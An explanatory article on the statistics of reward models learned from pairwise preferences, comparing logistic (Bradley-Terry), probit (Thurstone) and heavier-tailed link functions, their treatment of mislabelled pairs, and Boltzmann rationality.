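# Logistic, probit and classification objectives for learning reward models from pairwise preferences

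## How pairwise choices are turned into reward scores

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number meant to express how good the response is. Developers of chatbots build reward models because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. The reward model learns from a large set of these judgments to score responses that no person has read, and developers then use the scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

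Turning pairwise choices into reward scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between their scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the most common basis for training reward models, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which develops an alternative, reports that most reward-based methods use it.

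### Preference pairs

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response the annotator chose. The annotator may be a person or another AI model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the pair does not record whether the name or the caveat was the reason.

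In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's judgments of short video clips. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, such as marks out of ten. They also ran a test with simulated feedback, which removed human inconsistency. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons still worked much better than learning from the true reward totals, probably because the totals varied so much in scale. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

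In a comparison, each response also serves as a baseline for the other, whereas two people who both rate a response 7 may mean different things by it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons suffer less from bias and inconsistency than ratings. They also note that each label carries little information, so a reward model can easily learn to reward the wrong feature of a response. Some developers ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight points. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they mostly discard the strength before training and keep only which response was preferred.

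Annotators also disagree with one another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce every choice in data like that, so the scores have to predict the probability of each choice.

### From scores to probabilities

Write r(y) for the score of response y, leaving the prompt understood. The general model is

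P(y1 preferred to y2) = F(r(y1) − r(y2)).

The quantity in brackets is the score gap, the score of y1 minus the score of the other response. The link function F, or link, turns this gap into the probability that y1 is chosen. F must be increasing, so that a larger gap makes the choice of y1 more likely. It must also satisfy F(−z) = 1 − F(z), because swapping the two responses flips the sign of the gap and the two probabilities must still add up to one. It follows that F(0) = 1/2, so two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) lists nearly the same properties for comparison models in general, but requires only that F never decrease.

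The probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores, so responses with scores of 2 and 1 have the same odds as responses with scores of 102 and 101. Because each response has a single score, the model also cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that, under this model, if annotators choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Rock-paper-scissors preferences violate this rule for every link function F, so changing F does not help the model fit them.

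The Bradley-Terry model is one choice of F. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, long before anyone thought of applying it to chatbots. Each competitor i has a positive strength p(i) and beats j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)), so a competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), and divide top and bottom by exp(r(y1)):

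P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(y1)) / (exp(r(y1)) + exp(r(y2)))
= 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y1) − r(y2))))
= σ(r(y1) − r(y2)).

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic link. Other links, such as the probit link of Thurstone's 1927 model, come from other assumptions about the noise in people's judgments.

### The training loss, with one pair worked through

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor for each pair, σ(score gap), where the gap is now the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pair then contributes

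loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer, which the annotator chose, a score of 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3. The gap is 1.2, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77 ≈ 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −1.2, the probability 0.23 and the loss 1.46. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), or −0.23 in the first case and −0.77 in the second. A training step therefore raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one in both cases, but the slope is more than three times as steep when the model ranks the pair wrongly. At a gap of 4, the slope is only about 0.02 in magnitude.

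The loss never reaches zero, though, so training on a single choice would widen the gap without limit. Disagreement among annotators prevents this. If 100 annotators judge this pair and 77 choose Ramaphosa, the average loss is lowest where σ(gap) = 0.77, a gap of about 1.2. Under the logistic link, a score gap is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks one response over the other, here log(77/23). Under a different F, the same 77 choices would give a different gap.

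Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because 101.5 minus 100.3 is still 1.2. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the scores. If each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the zero point is undetermined separately for every prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, accordingly treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. Developers fix the zero by convention. Christiano and colleagues, for example, shifted and rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. Because a score of 3 means little by itself, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends evaluating a reward model on comparisons it has not seen and on the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating its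 raw score as an absolute measure.

Doubling both scores, however, widens the gap from 1.2 to 2.4 and raises the predicted probability from 0.77 to 0.92. Once the link function is fixed, the data therefore help determine the spread of the scores as well as their order.

### Ranking chatbots and scoring responses

AI researchers use the same formula for two different purposes. One is ranking chatbots from people's votes. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite an arena that compared 130 language models in more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. Each model has its own score, so the statistician has to estimate 130 numbers. In theory, estimating N scores from random pairings takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 130 models that is several hundred, up to a constant factor, so the arena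 has more than enough votes.

In reward modelling, the items compared are responses, and each typically appears in only one comparison. N responses therefore give N/2 comparisons, far below the theoretical minimum. If each response had a separate score parameter, the data would be nearly useless. Maximizing the likelihood would push the preferred response's score infinitely far above the other's, nothing would connect the responses in one pair with those in any other, and a new response would have no score.

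The method works because the reward model computes scores from the text. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the final layer of a language model, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. The network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers called features (Liu and colleagues count 4,096 in the LLaMA 7B model), and the score is a weighted sum of these. Because all responses share the same weights, training on a comparison between two answers about South Africa also shifts the scores of other answers with similar features. If the features stay fixed, the score gap is a weighted sum of feature differences, and fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to a 1973 paper by Springall and compare it to how sports analysts use a team's composition or funding to rate it before it has played many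 matches.

A response can be compared more than once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each response was in three to eight comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled them into the dataset as separate observations, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so the team switched to processing all the comparisons from one prompt together. Such rankings still compare responses only within a prompt.

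Sun and colleagues prove that when a neural network is fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, the error in its predicted preference probabilities shrinks to zero as the number of pairs n grows, provided the true preferences depend smoothly on the features and training gets close to the best possible fit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on this error shrinks like n^(−s/(s+d)), where d is the number of features and s measures smoothness. With d = 4,096 and s = 10, the exponent is about −0.002, so collecting more pairs barely lowers the bound. The theorem shows that the approach is sound in principle, but its success with tens of thousands of prompts must depend a good deal on something else, presumably features from pretraining that already separate good answers from bad ones fairly simply.

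### What the scores are for

Best-of-N sampling does not change the language model. The model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the scores are 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the user gets the first response, as they would if the scores were 70, 3, 5 and 2.

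Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the language model itself. Training adjusts the model to maximise

average score − τ × KL(trained model, starting model).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Liu and colleagues use this symbol, but many papers write β. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without the penalty the language model would move towards responses that exploit the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the best trained model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r(y)/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling cancels any constant added to all scores, but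 the size of the gaps between scores still affects the probabilities. With τ = 1, a gap of 1.2 multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by about 3.3, and a gap of 2.4 multiplies them by about 11.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model. They solved the same equation for the score. Writing π for the trained model's probabilities and π0 for the starting model's, the score of a response is τ log(π(y)/π0(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry loss the prompt term cancels, since only the gap enters, and what remains is

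loss = −log σ(τ log[π(chosen)/π0(chosen)] − τ log[π(rejected)/π0(rejected)]).

The language model now serves as its own reward model. Its training loss includes the logistic link, so any error in the link directly affects the language model.

This construction does not require the logistic function. Any increasing F with the right symmetry gives a loss, −log F(score gap), and a corresponding reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* defends the logistic form as a tractable likelihood, without claiming that human values are really logistic. Christiano and colleagues had already departed from it in 2017, assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random because people still make mistakes even when one option is far better. Their assumption gives F(z) = 0.9σ(z) + 0.05, which never rises above 0.95. These alternatives raise the question of whether the choice of F matters for the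 scores or for the language model that learns from them.

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to get that order right, a property they call order consistency. If they are correct, an ordinary classifier might be enough, without a probability model of human choice.

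## The logistic and probit links and how far apart they are

The probit and logistic links both follow from the same picture of a comparison. An annotator forms an impression of each response, equal to the response's true score plus a random error, and picks the response with the higher impression. So y1 wins when

r(y1) + e1 > r(y2) + e2,

or equivalently when e2 − e1 is smaller than the score gap. The link function is therefore the cumulative distribution of the difference between two errors: F(z) is the probability that this difference falls below z. Gaussian errors give the probit link. Errors from a less familiar distribution, the Gumbel, give the logistic link.

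### Gaussian errors

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people who compare the same two things on different occasions don't always give the same answer. His examples included lifted weights, handwriting samples and children's drawings. He supposed that the impression each object makes varies around a most common value, with a spread that can differ between objects.

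If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, their difference is also Gaussian, with variance s1² + s2² − 2c·s1·s2. Hence

P(y1 preferred to y2) = Φ((r(y1) − r(y2)) / √(s1² + s2² − 2c·s1·s2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Thurstone worked through five cases of this law, and Case V is the simplest. It assumes equal spreads and, in his derivation, uncorrelated errors, so the denominator becomes √2·s, or 1.4142 times the common spread. Choosing the unit of the scores so that √2·s = 1 leaves P = Φ(score gap), which is the probit link.

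Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal spreads to be more useful. Case V's assumption of equal spreads is usually left implicit in reward modeling. A dense technical answer that some annotators admire and others can't follow has a wider spread in perceived quality than a plain one, so its chance of winning depends on more than the score gap. Changing the link function F doesn't fix this, because F depends only on the score gap.

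Thurstone defined the psychological scale for a single observer as the one on which impressions are normally distributed, so he did not consider the Gaussian an assumption in that case. He conceded that it becomes one when many people each judge a pair once, but he thought it safe provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. Preference datasets for chatbots mostly pool the judgments of many people, so they need the assumption. Thurstone also suggested testing whether triangular or other distributions fitted better.

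In a probit model, Φ converts the difference between two items' scores into a preference probability. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, analysed the choices of 303 Viennese students among six universities for a semester abroad. London scored 0.982 and Paris 0.561, so the model's probability that a student prefers London to Paris is Φ(0.982 − 0.561) = Φ(0.421), or about 0.66.

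### Gumbel errors

The Gumbel distribution, called the double exponential in older papers, is a limiting distribution for the largest of many independent random quantities. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−x)). Its right tail is longer than its left, so an annotator with Gumbel errors sometimes overrates a response by a large amount but seldom underrates one by as much.

The easiest way to get from Gumbel errors to the logistic link is through waiting times. Let E be an exponential waiting time with mean 1, so that the chance of still waiting at time t is exp(−t). Then −log E has exactly the Gumbel distribution. Write the two errors as −log E1 and −log E2, and the condition for y1 to win becomes

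r(y1) − log E1 > r(y2) − log E2,

which is the same as E1·exp(−r(y1)) < E2·exp(−r(y2)). Each side is now a waiting time in its own right, and the first has rate p1 = exp(r(y1)) while the second has rate p2 = exp(r(y2)). The better response has the faster clock, and the response whose clock rings first wins. The first clock rings at time t with density p1·exp(−p1·t), and the second is still silent then with probability exp(−p2·t). Multiplying the two and adding up over all t gives

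P(y1 preferred to y2) = p1 / (p1 + p2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with p1 and p2 as the strengths.

The two links can also be derived from different psychological assumptions. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes a derivation from a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh, in which an impression is built from a large number of small stimuli. If the mind averages the stimuli, the impression is approximately Gaussian and the probit link follows. If the strongest stimulus alone decides the impression, extreme value theory gives a Gumbel, Weibull or Fréchet distribution, each of which leads to Bradley-Terry. An annotator who weighs everything in an answer would then fit Thurstone's model, while one who reacts only to its most striking feature would fit Bradley-Terry. However, the link alone cannot establish which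 of the two an annotator is doing.

### Why the link does not identify the errors

The logistic link also follows if the impressions themselves are exponential, with means equal to the strengths p1 and p2, and the larger impression wins. Hamilton and colleagues show that the first response again wins with probability p1 / (p1 + p2). On a logarithmic scale, the errors have the form log E, which is a mirrored Gumbel distribution with its long tail on the left. An annotator with these errors is prone to underrate responses badly, yet chooses between two responses exactly as an annotator with Gumbel errors does. This is because a comparison depends only on the difference between the two errors, and flipping the sign of both leaves the distribution of that difference unchanged.

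The link also depends on how the noise enters. If an exponential error is added to each score, instead of the score setting the exponential's mean, the difference between the errors has a Laplace distribution and the link is no longer logistic. The same non-logistic link can also arise from a mechanism that attaches no error to the options. In 1969 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that each option has a threshold and that a fluctuating level of excitation decides the choice. If the level clears only one threshold, the animal chooses that option; if it clears both, the animal chooses at random; if it clears neither, the process starts again. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that for pairs this mechanism is equivalent to adding exponential errors.

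Yellott showed that two models with independent, identically distributed errors make the same predictions for pairs exactly when their error differences have the same distribution up to a change of scale. The logistic link can therefore come from Gumbel errors, their mirror image, or at least one stranger distribution, which R. G. Laha constructed in 1964. Yellott remarked that nobody would ever be tempted to base a theory of choice on Laha's distribution. The Gaussian is the known exception. An exactly probit link would identify the error distribution because, by a theorem of Cramér, if the difference between two independent errors is Gaussian, both errors must be Gaussian.

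That result depends heavily on independence. An annotator in a generous mood may overrate both responses by the same amount, and that shared error cancels whatever its distribution. The two errors can also share a spread that varies from one comparison to the next. *Certified minimax normal-scale mixtures for the logistic-normal integral* (2026) uses the fact that the logistic curve is an exact mixture of normal curves with different scales. Suppose every comparison has Gaussian errors, but the spread varies because some annotators are careful and others hurried. For one particular distribution of spreads, the pooled choices follow the logistic link exactly, so Thurstone's model can hold for each judgment while the Bradley-Terry model holds for the pooled choices.

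A developer who trains on pairs with the logistic link does not have to assume that annotators have Gumbel errors, since many other mechanisms give the same probabilities.

### What choices among three responses add

Choices among three or more options can distinguish error distributions that pairwise choices cannot. Suppose annotators prefer A to B two times in three, prefer A to C two times in three, and are evenly divided between B and C. How often they pick A when they see all three depends on the error distribution.

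With Gumbel errors, the strengths are 2, 1 and 1, so A wins 2/4 = 50% of the time. With the mirror-image errors, A wins when an exponential variable with mean 2 exceeds two others with mean 1, which happens 53.3% of the time. With Gaussian errors, A wins about 51.6% of the time. The Gumbel and its mirror image give the same probabilities for every pair, but they differ by more than three percentage points in this three-way choice.

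Yellott proved that if a model with independent, identically distributed errors satisfies Luce's choice axiom, meaning that each option's share is proportional to its strength in triples as well as in pairs, then the errors must be Gumbel. Yellott also found a weaker condition with the same consequence. Suppose someone chooses among coffee, tea and milk, and then among equal numbers of identical cups of each, with a separate error for every cup. If the chance of choosing coffee must stay the same however many cups there are, the errors must be Gumbel. With Gaussian errors, adding cups slowly raises the favourite drink's share.

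Experiments with three options are enough to distinguish all the usual candidate distributions, including the normal, the gamma and the Gumbel. Yellott conjectured in 1977 that three options always suffice, but *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (Yellott, 1978) disproved this with a pair of rapidly oscillating densities that no three-option experiment can distinguish. *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) reports that such pairs exist for any number of options. These pairs are curiosities and don't affect the result for the Gumbel.

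The 1980 paper adds that if choices of the best option can't distinguish two of these models, full rankings of n options can't either. It also examines how ranking from best to worst and from worst to best can give the same order different probabilities, because Gumbel errors are asymmetric. For three options, these probabilities differ by at most 0.05, which is too little for most experiments to detect.

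The error distribution can also affect how much more information a judge's choice provides when there are more items to choose from. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017) studies how accurately one can estimate scores when each judge picks the best of k items. For a broad class of models that includes the Gumbel one, increasing k improves accuracy only a little. For some other error distributions, one choice among k items carries as much information as roughly k² independent pairwise comparisons. The rankings by OpenAI's labellers contained more than pairwise information, but the training loss split them into pairs, so the error distribution then mattered only through the link.

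### The two curves on one scale

Logistic and probit scores are in different units. In the South African example, 77 of 100 annotators chose the Ramaphosa answer, which implies a score gap of 1.21 under the logistic link and 0.74 under the probit link. Most of that difference comes from the units, so comparing the shapes of the two curves first requires a conversion factor.

The usual factor is 1.702. Camilli (1994), in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, traces it to a 1952 derivation by Haley, who looked for the factor that makes the largest vertical distance between the two curves as small as possible. With it,

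Φ(x) ≈ σ(1.702x),

and the two sides never differ by more than about 0.0095. Applied to the South African pair, the factor turns the logistic gap of 1.21 into 0.71, close to the probit value of 0.74. For the Viennese students, it gives a 67% chance of preferring London to Paris instead of 66%.

An absolute difference of one percentage point is negligible in the middle of the curve but not in the tails, where the probabilities themselves are much smaller than that. The table gives the chance of an upset, meaning that an annotator picks the response with the lower score. The score gap x is in probit units, and the logistic column uses σ(−1.702x).

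| Score gap x | Upset, probit | Upset, logistic | Logistic ÷ probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.4% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 2.28% | 3.22% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.602% | 4.5 |

At a gap of 3, an upset happens about once in 740 comparisons under the probit link and once in 166 under the logistic. At a gap of 4, upsets are about 35 times as frequent under the logistic link as under the probit. This ratio grows without limit as the gap x increases, because the probit tail shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2) and the logistic tail like exp(−1.702x).

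No other conversion factor would remove the discrepancy, because the ratio of the logistic gap to the probit gap changes with the probability. Linacre, in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function*, finds a ratio of about 1.6 near the middle, 1.65 at a probability of 0.80, 1.70 at 0.88 and 1.80 at 0.96. At 0.99 the ratio is nearly 2. The factor 1.702 is a compromise between regions of the curve. Matching the slopes at the centre would require a factor of 1.60, and matching the standard deviations would require 1.81.

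How often a reward model encounters this difference depends on how lopsided its pairs are. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, that rate would mean the better response won about 84% of the time. This corresponds to a gap very close to 1, where the curves are less than half a percentage point apart. Real pairs surely vary widely in difficulty, so some lie in the tails. Still, agreement this low suggests that much of the data comes from the region where the choice of link hardly matters.

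Because the two links use different units, a reward model trained with the probit loss will tend to produce scores about 1.6 or 1.7 times smaller than one trained with the logistic loss. Anyone who switches from logistic to probit before reinforcement learning should therefore reduce τ, the strength of the KL penalty, by about the same factor. Otherwise the penalty becomes stronger relative to the reward, and the effect of the change in units could be mistaken for an effect of the link.

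### Mislabelled pairs

The tails matter most when a label contradicts a large score gap. Suppose the model scores one response 3 units above another and the annotator picked the lower-scored one, perhaps by clicking the wrong button. The loss for this pair is −log F(−3), and the slope of −log F at −3 determines how strongly a training step narrows the gap.

For the logistic link in the common units, the slope at a gap of x has magnitude 1.702·σ(1.702x). It is 1.44 at a gap of 1, 1.65 at 2 and 1.69 at 3, and always stays below 1.702. For the probit link, the slope is the normal density at x divided by the upset probability Φ(−x). It is 1.53 at a gap of 1, 2.37 at 2, 3.28 at 3 and 4.23 at 4, and continues to grow nearly as fast as the gap.

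For strongly contradicted pairs, the logistic loss grows linearly with the gap, while the probit loss grows roughly as half the gap squared. Absolute and squared error differ in the same way when fitting a line to data with outliers. A single outlier can move the line a long way under squared error, but absolute error limits its influence.

The relative size of the slopes matters more than their overall size, which a developer can offset by changing the learning rate. The slope at a gap of zero, where the model gives both responses an equal chance of being preferred, serves as a baseline. A pair labelled against a gap of 3 has a slope about twice the baseline under the logistic loss and about four times the baseline under the probit loss. Correctly labelled pairs at the same gap have smaller slopes under the probit loss, so it takes about 740 of them to balance one mislabelled pair, compared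 with about 165 under the logistic loss. These numbers are the odds under each link that the higher-scored response is preferred.

The probit loss's stronger pull gives a label too much influence if the annotator made a mistake, but it is the correction training needs if the annotator is right and the model is badly wrong about the pair. The loss depends only on the gap and the label, so it is the same in both cases. Human annotators who disagree as often as OpenAI's did can be expected to give some contradictory labels at large gaps, which seems to favour the logistic loss without settling the choice.

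### Links with heavier tails, and some in between

*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) connects the logistic and probit links through a family of gamma models. It treats a comparison as a match in which two players score points at random, each at a steady rate, and the first to reach k points wins. Each player's time to reach k points is a gamma variable with shape k.

If k = 1, the first point decides the match. This is the race between two clocks again, so the result is Bradley-Terry. If k = 2, the match is the best of three points, and a player who wins each point with probability p wins the match with probability 3p² − 2p³. A longer match gives the weaker player less chance of winning. As k grows, each total time becomes nearly Gaussian because it is the sum of many small random waits, and with suitable rescaling the model approaches Thurstone's.

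The cauchit link has much heavier tails than either. It comes from the Cauchy distribution, and its formula is

F(z) = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π.

Under the cauchit link, the probability that the worse response wins falls only in proportion to 1/z as the reward gap z grows, so it remains appreciable even when the gap is very large. Ali and Aslam (2020), in *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis*, use a wider family of links based on Student's t-distribution. This family includes the cauchit, at one degree of freedom, and approaches the probit as the degrees of freedom increase.

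Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers by using the link F(z) = 0.9σ(z) + 0.05. With this link, the probability that a rater prefers the lower-reward option never falls below 5%, however large the reward difference z is.

The next table compares all five links at a gap of 3. The gamma and cauchit links are scaled to match the probit at a gap of 1, and the random-answer link uses the same factor of 1.702 as the plain logistic.

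| Link | Upset at a gap of 3 | Slope if the label contradicts the gap | Slope at ever larger gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 0.135% | 3.28 | keeps growing |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 0.40% | 2.07 | levels off at 2.17 |
| Logistic | 0.60% | 1.69 | levels off at 1.70 |
| Logistic with 10% random answers | 5.5% | 0.17 | falls to zero |
| Cauchit | 5.7% | 0.33 | falls to zero |

Links with heavier tails generally give less weight to surprising labels, although the last two rows show that the order is not strict. Under both of those links, the influence of a contradictory label eventually fades as the gap grows, so an extreme disagreement has almost no effect on training, as if the label were probably a mistake.

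The drawback of that protection is that a correct label will barely move the model when the model is badly wrong about a pair. The loss is also no longer convex, meaning that its curve doesn't bend upwards everywhere. With fixed features, any minimum that training finds under the logistic or probit loss is the best possible one, but under the cauchit or random-answer loss, training can settle in a worse minimum. A neural network whose features also change during training lacks that guarantee under any of these losses, so the weak response to correct labels is probably the more serious drawback.

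### Why the logistic became the default

Hamilton recalls that when he presented a poster on Bradley-Terry as a doctoral student, someone asked why anyone would choose it over Thurstone's model. He gave a vague answer about simplicity and analytic niceness, and the questioner looked unconvinced. The paper he later wrote with Tawn and Firth gives many better reasons, but convenience is still a large part of why people choose Bradley-Terry.

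The logistic link can be written in elementary functions, but Φ is an integral that cannot, so in 1952 people had to look up its values in tables rather than calculate them by arithmetic. Software now computes Φ just as readily as the logistic link, though a careless implementation can still fail. In single precision, the probit probability that the lower-scored response is preferred rounds to zero at a score gap of about 15, which makes its logarithm negative infinity. Programmers avoid this by using a function that computes log Φ directly.

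A closed formula is more of an advantage when people choose among more than two options. Vojnović and Yun point out that only special cases then have an explicit formula. With Gumbel errors, the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths, while Gaussian errors generally require computing an integral.

The logistic link also makes odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1, a probability of 0.857. The probit link gives 0.865 from the same odds, but the calculation needs a table or a computer. When every competitor has a separate score and the schedule of matches is given, the likelihood under the logistic link depends on the results only through each competitor's total wins. Hamilton and colleagues show that, among models that treat comparisons as independent, this property implies the Bradley-Terry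 model.

Software reinforced the habit of using the logistic link. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the documentation for the BradleyTerry2 package, explains that standard programs for generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, can fit the Bradley-Terry model directly. In machine learning, the Bradley-Terry loss is the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier applied to the difference between two scores, so anyone who can train such a classifier already has the code for a reward model.

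Software is no longer much of an obstacle to using other links. BradleyTerry2 lets the user replace the logistic link with the probit or the cauchit, and in a reward model the change affects only the line that computes the loss. The logistic remains in use because it is easy to work with, limits the influence of mislabelled pairs, and stays within one percentage point of the probit, the oldest alternative.

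## Boltzmann rationality and what it adds to the logistic formula

Researchers who train robots and chatbots from human feedback often reach the logistic link by another route, a theory of imperfect choice known as Boltzmann rationality. The name comes from statistical mechanics, where the same formula gives the probability that a physical system is in a state of a certain energy. A Boltzmann-rational person picks option c with probability proportional to exp(β r(c)), where r(c) is the reward of c, or how good it is by that person's own standards. Dividing by the sum over all the options c′ gives the probability itself:

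P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)).

The rationality coefficient β expresses how reliably the person picks the best option. Suppose three options have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. With β = 1, the person picks the best one about 71% of the time and the worst one 3.5% of the time. The person picks the best one 95% of the time with β = 3, and picks all three equally often with β = 0.

With only two options, the formula reduces to

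P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(β(r1 − r2)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap multiplied by β, so the curve for pairs is still logistic. The theory also extends the formula to larger sets of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of behaviour as Boltzmann-rational choices from a set of options that may never have been listed. Someone who compares two robot movements chooses between two options. Someone who demonstrates a movement chooses among all possible movements, and someone who switches the robot off chooses that over letting it continue. A single reward function can then explain all of this behaviour.

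The theory also interprets the reward r as what the person really wants, and the choice of a lower-reward option as a failure to get it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as a model of an inability to optimise the true reward. The formula doesn't require this interpretation. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose instead that an annotator has an implicit probability distribution p over responses and prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Under this assumption, preferring the less probable response is not a mistake. They prove that the best-fitting reward model then learns the logarithm of p, up to a constant.

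### Why comparisons cannot reveal β

Suppose one annotator judges the same pair many times, with no memory of earlier answers, and picks the first response 77% of the time. The logistic formula fixes the product β(r1 − r2) at about 1.2. This result fits both a careful annotator with β = 3 who sees a reward gap of 0.4 and a careless one with β = 0.1 who sees a gap of 12. Judging more pairs doesn't separate β from the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability unchanged.

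Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β therefore requires a calibration reward, meaning a task where the researcher already knows each option's reward. The reverse problem is easier. For sequential tasks, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) derives how to recover each action's advantage from the choice probabilities once β is known. The formula divides the logarithm of each probability by β, so an error in the assumed β rescales every recovered advantage.

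Anyone who trains a reward model also assumes that β is positive. Choices alone can't establish this, because β = 1 with a reward of r and β = −1 with a reward of −r give the same probabilities. A person who tries to maximise r therefore chooses exactly like one who has the opposite rewards, −r, and tries to minimise them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out explanations in which people try to minimise their own rewards.

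If two annotators had the same rewards, their choices would determine the ratio of their β values, but not either value alone. For example, if one picks the better response of a pair 77% of the time and the other picks it 92% of the time, the second annotator's β is about twice the first's.

Most developers set β = 1, so the scale of the learned scores depends partly on how reliable the annotators were. This doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, because rescaling the scores doesn't change their order. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, less careful annotators lead to smaller score gaps, so training changes the language model less, just as it would if the responses had been closer in quality.

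### Luce's choice axiom

The oldest argument for the formula rests on an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks, they must still do so when milk is also offered.

The formula follows if every option has some chance of being picked. Let v(c) be the odds of choosing c over a fixed reference option. The odds between any two options are then the ratio of their v values on every menu, so the probability of choosing c is v(c) divided by the sum of the v values on the menu. Writing v(c) = exp(β r(c)) gives Boltzmann rationality.

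However, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that the axiom places no restriction on choice probabilities when every menu has two options, since there is no third option to add or remove. Probit probabilities for pairs therefore satisfy it, just as logistic ones do.

What singles out the logistic link among pairs is a separate condition, Luce's product rule. For any three options, it equates two products:

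P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C).

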